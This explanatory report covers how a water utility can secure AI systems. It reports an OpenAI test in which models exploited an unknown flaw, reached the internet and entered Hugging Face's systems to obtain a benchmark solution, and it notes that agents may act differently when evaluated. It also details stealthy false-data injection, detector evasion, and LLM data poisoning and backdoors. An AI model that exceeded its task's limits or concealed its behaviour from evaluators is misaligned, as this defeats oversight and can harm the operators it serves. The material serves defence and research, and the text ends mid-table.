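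From late October 2025, attackers also stole and used tokens from Gainsight, another business application, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. In 2026 an intruder used a token from an AI office tool to enter internal systems at Vercel, a web infrastructure company. The tool's maker, Context, says in *Security Update* that Vercel was not a customer. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings seem to have allowed this. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* reports that the intruder also reached some of Vercel's stored configuration values. A utility's inventory therefore has to include AI tools that employees connect on their own, and its administrators should block such connections unless someone has approved them.

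### Protecting the access, and how each measure can fail

ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic key, and keeping a register of approved agents. Services then refuse any agent or key not on the register. CISA adds that logs should distinguish the AI system from human users and other machines. The utility's SCADA server currently treats the agent's commands as if an operator had typed them. With a separate identity, investigators could see which changes the agent made, and staff could block it without locking out an operator.

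A separate identity fails if the attacker steals the key. It also doesn't by itself stop a confused deputy attack, because the agent signs the harmful request with its genuine key. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, notes that common identity systems such as OAuth assume a predictable program acting for one known party. An agent may work for many people and pass tasks to other agents, so a log can show which agent made a change without showing who asked for it.

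Short-lived credentials expire when a job is finished. If Zscaler's token had expired when the company stopped using Drift, the intruder could not have used it in August. But The Hacker News reports that the intruder also stole refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Short expiry times achieve little if an attacker can steal both kinds of token from the same place. The lifetime also has to suit the action. A 15-minute token lasts longer than the 10 minutes in which low pressure could cut off the hospital.

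Operators can also restrict where a token works, as Okta did by allowing only approved internet addresses. Many providers do not offer address restrictions, and Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting them up can take days or weeks of testing. Another method, proof of possession, ties the token to one program, which must use a secret key to prove it is the rightful holder. Both methods could fail against an attacker inside the supplier's systems, who may be able to use the approved address and the secret key.

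A central service verifies the agent's identity and rights before every action, instead of only at start-up, so a right ends as soon as staff withdraw it. This won't stop a confused deputy if the service checks only the agent's rights. At the utility, it should also check whether the contractor who wrote the ticket may request a change on that stretch of pipe. The utility has to decide in advance what happens if the service fails. Refusing the agent's requests is safer here, because operators can still enter values by hand.

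Separating reading from acting keeps untrusted text away from powerful permissions. ASD's ACSC suggests distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent at the utility could read the tickets and fill in a short form with a pipe number and a proposed pressure. A second program, which never sees the tickets, would show the form to an operator and send the approved value to the SCADA server. An attacker could then request only what fits the form. A false value in the right format would still reach the operator. The separation would also be worthless if both programs used the same account.

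One-way data transfer limits access to the plant. CISA prefers designs in which the operational technology (OT) network sends data out to the AI system, so the system does not need standing access to OT. Where the data has to reach the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and a holding area whose contents staff can audit. An attacker who takes over an AI system on the business network then cannot use that link to reach the plant.

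The link does not protect data that has left the plant, and CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack. The link also cannot stop an operator from carrying out bad advice by hand. An agent that changes set-points needs some route into OT, so the utility cannot use one and keep full one-way separation.

All of these restrictions make an agent less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks, which are one of the main reasons to use an agent.

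### The dispute over autonomy

ASD's ACSC and CISA recommend using AI agents only for low-risk tasks for now and keeping language models out of safety decisions in operational technology. They argue that these models may invent plausible falsehoods, that people often cannot work out why a model made a decision, and that automated actions in tightly connected systems raise the risk of cascading failures. Testing may not show how an agent will behave in use, because agents can behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies therefore want operators to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency until methods for evaluating agents mature.

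The main argument for more autonomy is speed. In the Monterrey intrusion, an attacker's AI model found the link to industrial equipment within hours, and a severe disturbance on a power grid can take effect in under two seconds. If a person has to approve every defensive step, the defence may come too late, and someone under pressure may approve whatever appears on the screen. Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that approval steps users click through create only an illusion of oversight. It also points to research on agents that detect threats and search for vulnerabilities. CISA lists "autonomous defense" of OT and office systems among the functions found on business networks.

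Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor CISA proposes letting a language model make safety decisions in a plant, and they are partly discussing different actions, so their positions are closer than they appear.

Speed alone is a weak reason to use AI. Protective relays on a power grid act in a fraction of a second by following fixed rules. AI is more useful where nobody can write the rule in advance, such as when recognising an unfamiliar intrusion among thousands of log entries. Even then, whether it should be allowed to act depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake interrupts one person's work, but disconnecting the SCADA server could leave the control room unable to monitor the plant. An attacker might provoke that response on purpose. A defensive agent also needs broad access to be useful, which makes it a valuable target.

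The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave advice on this question on 24 July, after an OpenAI test went beyond its intended limits. OpenAI had given several AI models a benchmark task to measure their hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, gained access to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards it normally applies, so the agency cautions that the test does not reflect ordinary use.

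Both sides can cite this test. It suggests that defenders may soon face attacks too fast and complex for people to handle alone. It also shows that agents with strong hacking skills can exceed the limits of their task, and a defensive agent might need many of the same skills. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, give agents more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows, and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

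The advice does not list which defensive actions count as lower-risk, so each operator has to classify them as it would any other action. The example utility could let a defensive agent disconnect an office laptop or suspend the maintenance agent's account without approval, because staff can quickly reverse either step and the plant can run without the laptop and the maintenance agent. The utility should let the defensive agent recommend cutting a connection to the SCADA server, but not cut it.

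## Protecting the system from falsified sensor data

An AI decision system can work as its designers intended and still make a harmful decision if an attacker falsifies the measurements it reads. Least privilege limits the damage but does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can falsify the data without any of the system's permissions.

Suppose the example utility's reservoir is 6 metres deep when full, so each metre of depth holds 1,000 cubic metres, an hour's supply at average demand. If the water is 5 metres deep but an attacker makes the level sensors report 6, the scheduling model's plan will include an hour's supply that does not exist.

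Falsely low readings can also do harm by starting a pump that should stay off and making a tank overflow. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) discusses this risk using data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Researchers ran the testbed for eleven days and attacked it 36 times during the last four. Several attacks aimed to empty or overfill tanks, and others to break pipes or stop filtration.

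### Why a consistency check can miss the attack

Operators of large networks rarely rely on one reading. They use state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of a process from many imperfect measurements. The usual model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the state the operator wants to know, and e is the measurement error. The matrix H gives the readings each state should produce. On a power grid, x might contain the voltage angle at each node and z the power flowing along each line. H comes from the layout and electrical properties of the network.

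The software finds the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual readings, z. The remaining differences are the residual, r = z − Hx̂. The software squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root to get the residual norm, then raises an alarm if the norm exceeds a threshold. This test is good at finding a single broken sensor, because that sensor's readings are inconsistent with the others.

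Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this test. The attacker picks a false change in the state, c, and adds the error a = Hc to the measurements. This is exactly how the readings would change if the state really had changed by c, so the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is:

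(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the attack doesn't change the residual. The attacker can therefore make the estimate wrong by any amount without making an alarm more likely.

A tank with three level sensors illustrates the same effect. Each sensor should read the true level, so H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of their readings. The water is at 5 metres, the sensors have no errors of their own, and the alarm sounds when the residual norm exceeds 0.5 metres.

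| Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residual norm (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | No alarm, correct level |
| 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | 0.82 | Alarm, and the false reading stands out |
| 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 0.82 | Alarm, but the true reading stands out |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | No alarm, level wrong by 1 m |

If an attacker raises one of three equal readings by 1 unit, the readings differ from their average by 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The squares of these differences add up to 0.67, whose square root is 0.82. If the attacker raises all three readings by the same amount, each still matches the average, so the test can't detect the change.

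Two false readings do set off the alarm, but the usual response makes matters worse. A majority vote discards the correct reading of 5 metres, and because the two false readings agree, the estimate settles at 6 metres. *Jamming aided Generalized Data Attacks* (2015) describes the equivalent on a power grid, where an attacker who falsifies more than half of the readings needed for a fully hidden attack can cause the estimator to discard the correct readings as bad data. An operator who gets such an alarm should therefore have someone look at the tank before removing the reading that disagrees.

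On a larger network, the attacker has to change every measurement that depends on the falsified part of the state, as *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) explains. This generally means altering many meters in a coordinated way, although the layout of some networks reduces the number to a few, according to *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016). A more sensitive residual test would not help, because the false readings are the ones a different real state would produce, as *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) points out. Defenders therefore need further information, such as physical constraints on which states are plausible.

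### Hiding from a learned detector

A model trained on past data to learn how a process normally behaves might detect an unusual state even when all the sensors agree on it. *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015) reported that learned detectors found hidden attacks more often than methods that rely on state estimation. But an attacker can adapt by altering the readings until the detector classifies them as normal, a technique security researchers call evasion.

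Learned detectors can have blind spots much like the residual test's. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Separate models used the recordings to judge the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. The study's anomaly detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel and gave false alarms on about 3% of normal cycles.

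Those figures look respectable, but they describe random faults. The researchers then assumed that an attacker controlled between one and four channels and calculated:

Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ for which u·b = 1

The list b contains the attacker's changes, J describes how the detector's residual responds to small changes, and u describes how the model's prediction responds. Γ is therefore the least evidence an attacker must leave for each unit of harm. It was zero for 64.7% of the combinations of channels and predicted component. In those cases, some small coordinated change would shift the prediction without shifting the residual, to a first approximation.

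For one pair of sensors, Γ was about 450 times as large for the model that assessed the cooler as for the one that assessed the accumulator. A detector can thus protect one decision well but barely protect another made from the same readings.

A low Γ does not guarantee a successful attack, because the formula describes small changes and a useful attack may need a large one. When Chebolu and colleagues ran complete attacks designed around the model's decision, 12% to 17% produced a falsely reassuring answer, but the detector raised an alarm in about half of all attempts. Γ is more useful for deciding which sensors to check first. Ten checks guided by Γ found a median of four real weaknesses, while checking in random order found none. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each group of sensors affected the prediction and not on the detector, did about equally well.

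The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in an experiment on physical equipment. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, built a testbed that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank, using Siemens controllers and commercial network equipment. They trained two cooperating AI agents in simulation to attack it. One chose when to act and for how long, and the other chose which control messages to delay. Late messages, like false data, give a controller a wrong picture of the process, but this is not strictly false data injection because the agents left the values in the messages unchanged.

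Five neural-network detectors flagged between 84% and 99% of the malicious activity when the attacker delayed messages at random. The table shows how they performed against the trained agents' stealthier strategy, before and after retraining on examples of the attack.

| Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Share detected before retraining | Share detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69–70% | 68–71% |
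| Partial | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Complete | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

The fall in detection of up to 99.95% reported in the paper applies only to an attacker who knows everything about the detectors. The stealthy attack also had a modest physical effect, moving the process about 3% from its set-points. A 3% error may spoil a batch of medicine but might not matter in a water tank. Retraining helped least where the attacker knew nothing, which is probably the most common case. The best combination of defences averaged 52% across all the attacks. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that use physical rules.

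Altering values is the better-studied method. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a detector for WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild it. Because it is trained only on normal operation, it rebuilds abnormal readings badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. The attacker searches for changes to the readings that make this error small.

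With no concealment, the detector flagged 68% of the moments when the plant was under attack. An attacker who knew how the detector worked and altered the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors cut this to 12%. An attacker who did not know how it worked, but controlled the sensors connected to a single controller, cut it to 36%. In a live trial on the testbed, where the attacker controlled every reading, the detector detected four of five physical manipulations when the researchers did not hide them and none when they falsified the readings.

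Replaying old, normal readings worked much less well for an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors. On a simulated water network with 43 sensors, this set off more alarms than leaving the attack unconcealed until the attacker controlled about 40 of them, because the replayed readings clashed with the genuine ones. Other researchers needed fewer sensors on SWaT. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work in which attackers could hide real attacks from a detector by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

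An attacker who can change commands as well as readings can hide the effect of those commands. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, simulated this on a model of fluoride dosing at a plant in Malaysia. The attacker changes the dose, predicts how the fluoride reading will respond, and subtracts that response from the reading before it reaches the controller. If the attacker's model of the plant is wrong by a factor α, the trace left in the reading is:

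trace = |1 − α| × effect of the false command

If an attacker raises the fluoride level by 10% and falsifies the reading using a model that is 5% off, the reading changes by only 0.5%, which ordinary sensor noise may hide. In more than 10,000 simulations, a detector that looks for slow changes in a sensor's pattern was more consistent than CUSUM, a common method that adds up small deviations. Both had trouble detecting the attack when the attacker's model was accurate. The study covers one simplified process and does not show how often the attack would succeed at a real plant.

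Anyone comparing detectors should also ask how the supplier measured the detection rate. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) warns that test data can leak into the training data, which makes results unreliable. A detector may also have learned from data that an attacker had already corrupted. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examined this problem with eleven detectors.

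### Authenticating the sensors

The most direct defence is to check that each reading comes from the right device and that nobody has changed it on the way. The sensor, or the controller it is wired to, uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the reading and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false reading, and the receiver can use the counter to detect old readings that have been resent. A trusted timestamp would also allow it to detect messages that arrive late.

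Few plants have this protection. In guidance from February 2026, quoted by MeriTalk, CISA says that many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for over two decades. The agency interviewed operators to find out why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Two reasons are cost and fear of interruptions, since a mistake with the keys could make a controller reject genuine readings.

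A cheaper option is to leave the old equipment in place and add gateways that authenticate traffic between parts of the network. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this does not protect communications beyond the gateway. An attacker with access to the cable between a sensor and its gateway could still change a reading before the gateway authenticates it.

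Authentication proves where a reading came from but not that it is true. Someone who changes a sensor's calibration, or takes over the controller that holds the key, can send false readings with valid authentication codes. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could also alter the data on the computer that runs the detector or the historian. At the example utility, the anomaly detector and the scheduling model both read from the historian, so each should check the codes itself. If only a gateway at the edge of the network checks them, an attacker could still easily falsify all the readings at once in the historian.

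### Measuring the same thing in different ways

If all three level sensors in the example report through one controller, they are not independent, because an attacker who takes over that controller can falsify all three readings. Adding a second kind of measurement that travels over a separate route gives better protection than adding more sensors of the same kind. The utility could combine an ultrasonic sensor above the water with a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, and connect the gauge to the control room by its own line.

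A second instrument at each site costs money to buy, connect and calibrate. Staff also have to decide what to do when the two instruments disagree, which will occasionally happen because of ordinary faults. The defence fails if both instruments are connected to a shared component, such as a historian (the database that stores sensor readings) or a maintenance laptop that can reconfigure both.

A well-chosen extra check may rule out many undetected attacks. Chebolu and colleagues also tested a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources, and found six combinations of sources through which an attacker could cause harm undetected. A direct check on the fertiliser data reduced these to two, and a further check on the acreage removed the remaining two. The model was linear and had nothing to do with infrastructure, but the same calculation applies to an industrial plant.

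### Checking the readings against physical laws

Water does not disappear, so the readings from a reservoir should satisfy a simple balance:

change in stored volume = inflow − outflow

With the pumps off and customers using 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the water level in the example reservoir should fall by 1 metre an hour. If the level sensors still report 6 metres after two hours, 2,000 cubic metres are unaccounted for. To hide the discrepancy, the attacker would have to falsify the outflow meter too, and its reading would not match those of the meters further down the network.

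*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Adepu and Mathur that used rules of this kind, called process invariants, to detect attacks on a water treatment system. Checking these rules costs almost nothing where the flow meters already exist, and an operator can understand why the alarm sounded. Pasikhani and colleagues recommend simple limits on how fast a value can change for the same reasons.

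The check's weakness is that it has to tolerate some imbalance, because meters are imprecise and pipes leak. If it tolerates 3% of the outflow, or 30 cubic metres an hour, an attacker could overstate the level by another 3 centimetres every hour and reach 72 centimetres in a day without failing the check. Having someone read a gauge at the reservoir once a day would limit how far the error can grow.

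### Sending a deliberate test signal

Operators can also make a small change at a time an attacker cannot predict and see whether the readings respond. The utility might run a pump for five minutes and check that flow and pressure rise as they should. If an attacker is replaying yesterday's readings, the expected rise won't appear. Erba and colleagues assumed that the plant did not probe for manipulation like this, so their results provide little evidence of how well their attacks would survive it.

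Each test slightly disturbs the process, uses energy and wears the equipment, and some processes can't tolerate it. A test signal can also miss an attacker like the one Mattos and colleagues simulated, who subtracts only the effect of the false command from the sensor reading. The plant still responds to the operator's test, and the reading shows that response as expected. A signal sent over the link that the attacker controls therefore proves only that the plant is connected, unless the operator checks the result with an instrument outside that link.

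### Protecting a minimum set of measurements

A utility that cannot afford to secure every sensor can choose the ones that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives the condition for power grids. If the protected measurements are sufficient on their own to determine the part of the state that the operator cares about, no undetectable attack on that part remains. In terms of the earlier model, with H restricted to the rows for the protected meters, written H_P, the condition for protecting the whole state is:

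H_P c = 0 only when c = 0

To fake any change in the state, the attacker would then have to alter at least one reading that they cannot touch. For the tank, one protected sensor is enough. If the attacker raises the other two to 6 metres, the protected sensor still reads 5 and the alarm sounds. The utility must also make sure its software never discards the protected reading in a majority vote. A grid needs at least as many protected measurements as it has unknown quantities, so the saving there is smaller.

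This defence depends on the protected sensors working. If the single protected level sensor drifts or breaks, the utility loses both its measurement and its proof. The choice of sensors also depends on H, so engineers have to repeat the calculation when they add a pipe or take a power line out of service.

### Do real intruders have this much access and knowledge?

These attacks assume an intruder who controls the right sensors, understands the process and knows how the detector works. Real attacks on water systems have been much cruder. Mattos and colleagues collected 30 incidents from the past 11 years and found none that contaminated the water supply, which they attribute largely to operators switching to manual control. During a reported attack on a Norwegian dam in 2025, the intruders tried to enter an obviously abnormal value of 999%.

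The experiments support part of this objection, because the lowest detection rates in *Baiting AI* require the attacker to have complete knowledge. Thapa and colleagues add that AI security research often assumes transparent models and controlled test environments, while operators have to deal with old equipment, opaque products and continuous operation. Their criticism applies equally to tests of attacks and defences.

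Attackers can get this knowledge more easily than the objection suggests, however. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) built hidden attacks on simulated power grids from observed sensor data, without knowing H. These attacks worked as well as ones that used H, and readings from a small fraction of the sensors could be enough to build them. On WADI, an attacker who controlled all the sensors but knew nothing about the detector used 16 hours of normal data to cut detection from 68% to 24%. Chebolu and colleagues found that attackers who trained their own copies of the models still caused between about a third and all of the harm that full knowledge allowed.

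It is uncertain whether intruders spend time learning a process. The group that attacked South Staffordshire Water in Britain was in its network for a long time before causing visible disruption, which is consistent with such preparation but does not prove it. Mattos and colleagues think investigators are probably missing this activity, but evidence would be just as lacking if intruders had never tried it.

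Access is the harder requirement for an attacker to meet at a plant where sensors report through separate controllers. It is much easier to get at the example utility, where an intruder who can write to the historian can falsify every reading that the detector and the scheduling model receive. The utility should therefore restrict who can change the historian and install one level gauge that reports by another route before it buys a more sophisticated detector.

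## Securing training data, models and suppliers

The readings in the example utility's historian also serve as training data. A supplier trained the scheduling model on several years of them and retrains it every spring. Falsifying one evening's readings can spoil one schedule, but an attacker who alters the stored readings before the spring retraining can spoil the model itself, which will keep producing bad schedules after the utility has shut the attacker out. An attacker could also tamper with the finished model, the software around it or a later update, and would likewise do so before the utility switches the system on.

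### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. The simplest form makes the model worse in general. For example, if an attacker lowered the demand figures in the historian, the scheduling model would learn to pump too little, and operators would probably notice within days that the reservoirs were running low.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be an unusual phrase for a language model, or a particular combination of electricity price and reservoir level for the scheduling model. The scheduling model would produce good schedules on all other days.

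An ordinary acceptance test runs the model on past data and checks the results. If the trigger occurs by chance on a fraction p of days, the probability that a test covering n days includes it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs on one day in 10,000 and the utility tests the model on a full year of data, the test has a 3.6% chance of including the trigger. For a 95% chance, the utility would need about 82 years of data. An attacker can also choose as the trigger a combination that has never occurred, and then no amount of past data will reveal the backdoor.

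### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Large language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on smaller sets of chosen examples. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could plant poisoned text on one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

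Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

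A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

This doesn't show that 250 documents could make an AI system lower the pressure in a water main. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safeguards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers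 harder than writing them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor intended to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear during normal work on that company's computers.

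The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

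An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often than the table's success rates. The attack also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training text contained roughly 500,000 of them. In the one training run with 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. But the attack grew stronger with model size, and commercial models are much larger than the ones tested.

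An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data needs much less poisoned data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

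These studies differ on whether later training with clean data removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a further round of clean training deactivated the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that switched the model's language faded slowly. The one Hu and colleagues planted survived three further stages of training. The researchers planted different behaviours at different stages, so a buyer can't assume that retraining will remove a backdoor.

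An attacker can also poison the manuals or past tickets that a system looks up while it runs, without touching its training data. The operator should therefore control who can add or change these documents.

### Looking for a backdoor

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Tools for inspecting models are improving, but each finds only certain kinds of backdoor.

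Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoored models, which tend to memorise the training examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, searches them for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable, and ranks the likely triggers. It often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one can be enough to activate the backdoor.

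In tests on backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a buyer cannot use it on a model that a supplier offers only over the internet.

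A topic can also be a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 passages the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a backdoor's trigger phrase in a model's weights (its learned numbers) without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. However, an attacker who knew about the method could train the model so that the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

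All these tools are for language models and would not help with the pump schedule. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models. It is the final report of a research programme by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In that programme, searching a model's weights for statistical anomalies worked best on small models for which investigators had a set of reference models to compare with. The scheduling model is small, but the utility would need its supplier to provide the reference models. Methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another.

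The programme found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. A suspicious result therefore doesn't prove sabotage, although an attacker could exploit either kind of weakness.

Another approach is to detect when a backdoor activates. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even on a language model trained to evade detection. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would perform against an unknown attacker.

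Operators who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it completely. Reese and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, because traces may remain after a repair. A utility that suspects its model has a backdoor should replace the model with a version it trusts.

### Tampered files, libraries, services and updates

An attacker can also compromise an AI system by hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file. Microsoft warns that such code can run as soon as a computer loads the model, so opening an infected file just to test it is enough to compromise the computer. Technicians should therefore scan a model file for malware before opening it, and then open it on an isolated computer. Malware scanners can find this code, but they don't detect a backdoor in the model's weights.

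AI systems also depend on software libraries that other people maintain. In March 2026, an attacker compromised versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, on a public package store (*Preflight*, 2026, citing the project's security notice). A company could have installed one of these versions without choosing to if its software automatically fetched the newest release or if a supplier's product included the library.

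An intruder who breaches the supplier of a hosted service can reach many customers at once, as the Salesloft thefts showed. The supplier can also replace the model without the customer installing anything, so a system may be running a different model the day after it passes its acceptance test.

Update channels carry similar risks even when the software runs on the customer's own equipment, as in the CrowdStrike failure. An attacker who controlled such a channel could send out a model that worked normally until its trigger appeared.

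The LiteLLM incident involved a software package, the Salesloft incident involved stolen credentials, and neither is known to have involved a backdoored model. A utility with little time should therefore check its software libraries and its suppliers' access before paying for a backdoor scan.

### What the buyer should do

The buyer's first task is to make an inventory, called an AI bill of materials, that lists the model and its version, the training data, the software libraries, the hosting company and the update channel. CISA advises operators to request a bill of materials from their suppliers, ask where the models are hosted, and record which other components rely on the AI. Once the compromise of LiteLLM became public, a company with such a list could have checked within minutes whether it was running an affected version, but the list would not have helped anyone detect the compromise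 earlier. It also won't show that someone has poisoned a model whose name and version are correct, because it records what a component is supposed to be.

The buyer also needs records of where each dataset came from, who has changed it and when. Each record should include a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing hashes, a utility could discover that someone had edited its historical readings between storage and training, but it would miss readings that were already false when they were stored. For a large language model, the records will always be incomplete, because no organisation can check all the public text used in pretraining.

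Suppliers can protect the finished model and its updates by signing each file with a secret key. The buyer's computer then refuses any file whose signature does not match. This would stop an attacker who replaces a model on a download server, but not one who steals the key or poisons the model before the supplier signs it. Signatures would have helped with a package like LiteLLM only if the attacker could not also sign the false versions.

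With a staged roll-out, the buyer tries each new version on a few systems before installing it everywhere. CISA recommends starting on test equipment, moving to a realistic copy of the plant, and only then going into production. Operators should also keep a backup of a known good state. Staged roll-outs work well against faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike's customers had been able to try the update on a few computers first, most would probably have avoided the crash. A dormant backdoor would pass every stage, though, and restoring the previous version won't help if that version contains the backdoor too. Delay is also risky, because an update may fix a weakness that attackers are already using. The buyer should have a faster route for urgent security fixes, with fewer tests but the same signature check and backup.

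The contract should state who at the supplier can access the system, by what route and for how long. It should also say whether the supplier may train models on the buyer's data and where it stores that data. CISA wants suppliers to tell customers about signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as about ordinary security flaws. A term requiring notice within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion might have warned Zscaler earlier in the Salesloft case, but only if Salesloft had noticed the intrusion sooner. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and could do better by negotiating jointly with neighbouring utilities.

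Finally, the operator needs the right and the technical means to switch AI features off. CISA says the contract should specify when this is possible and give the operator control. Some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so before signing, the buyer should test whether the equipment still runs with the AI disabled. Switching the AI off works against any kind of tampering, including a backdoor that nobody can find or remove. But it helps only after someone suspects a problem, and it cannot undo what the AI has already done, such as releasing water from the reservoir.

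### Applying the list to the pump-scheduling model

The scheduling model learns mainly from the utility's own readings, so text on the public web does not threaten it. The utility should worry more about the historian, the supplier's staff and how the new model arrives each spring. The table shows how the measures would perform against five attacks.

| Attack | What would probably catch it | How it could still succeed |
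|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces the model file on the supplier's server | The signature check | The outsider also has the signing key |
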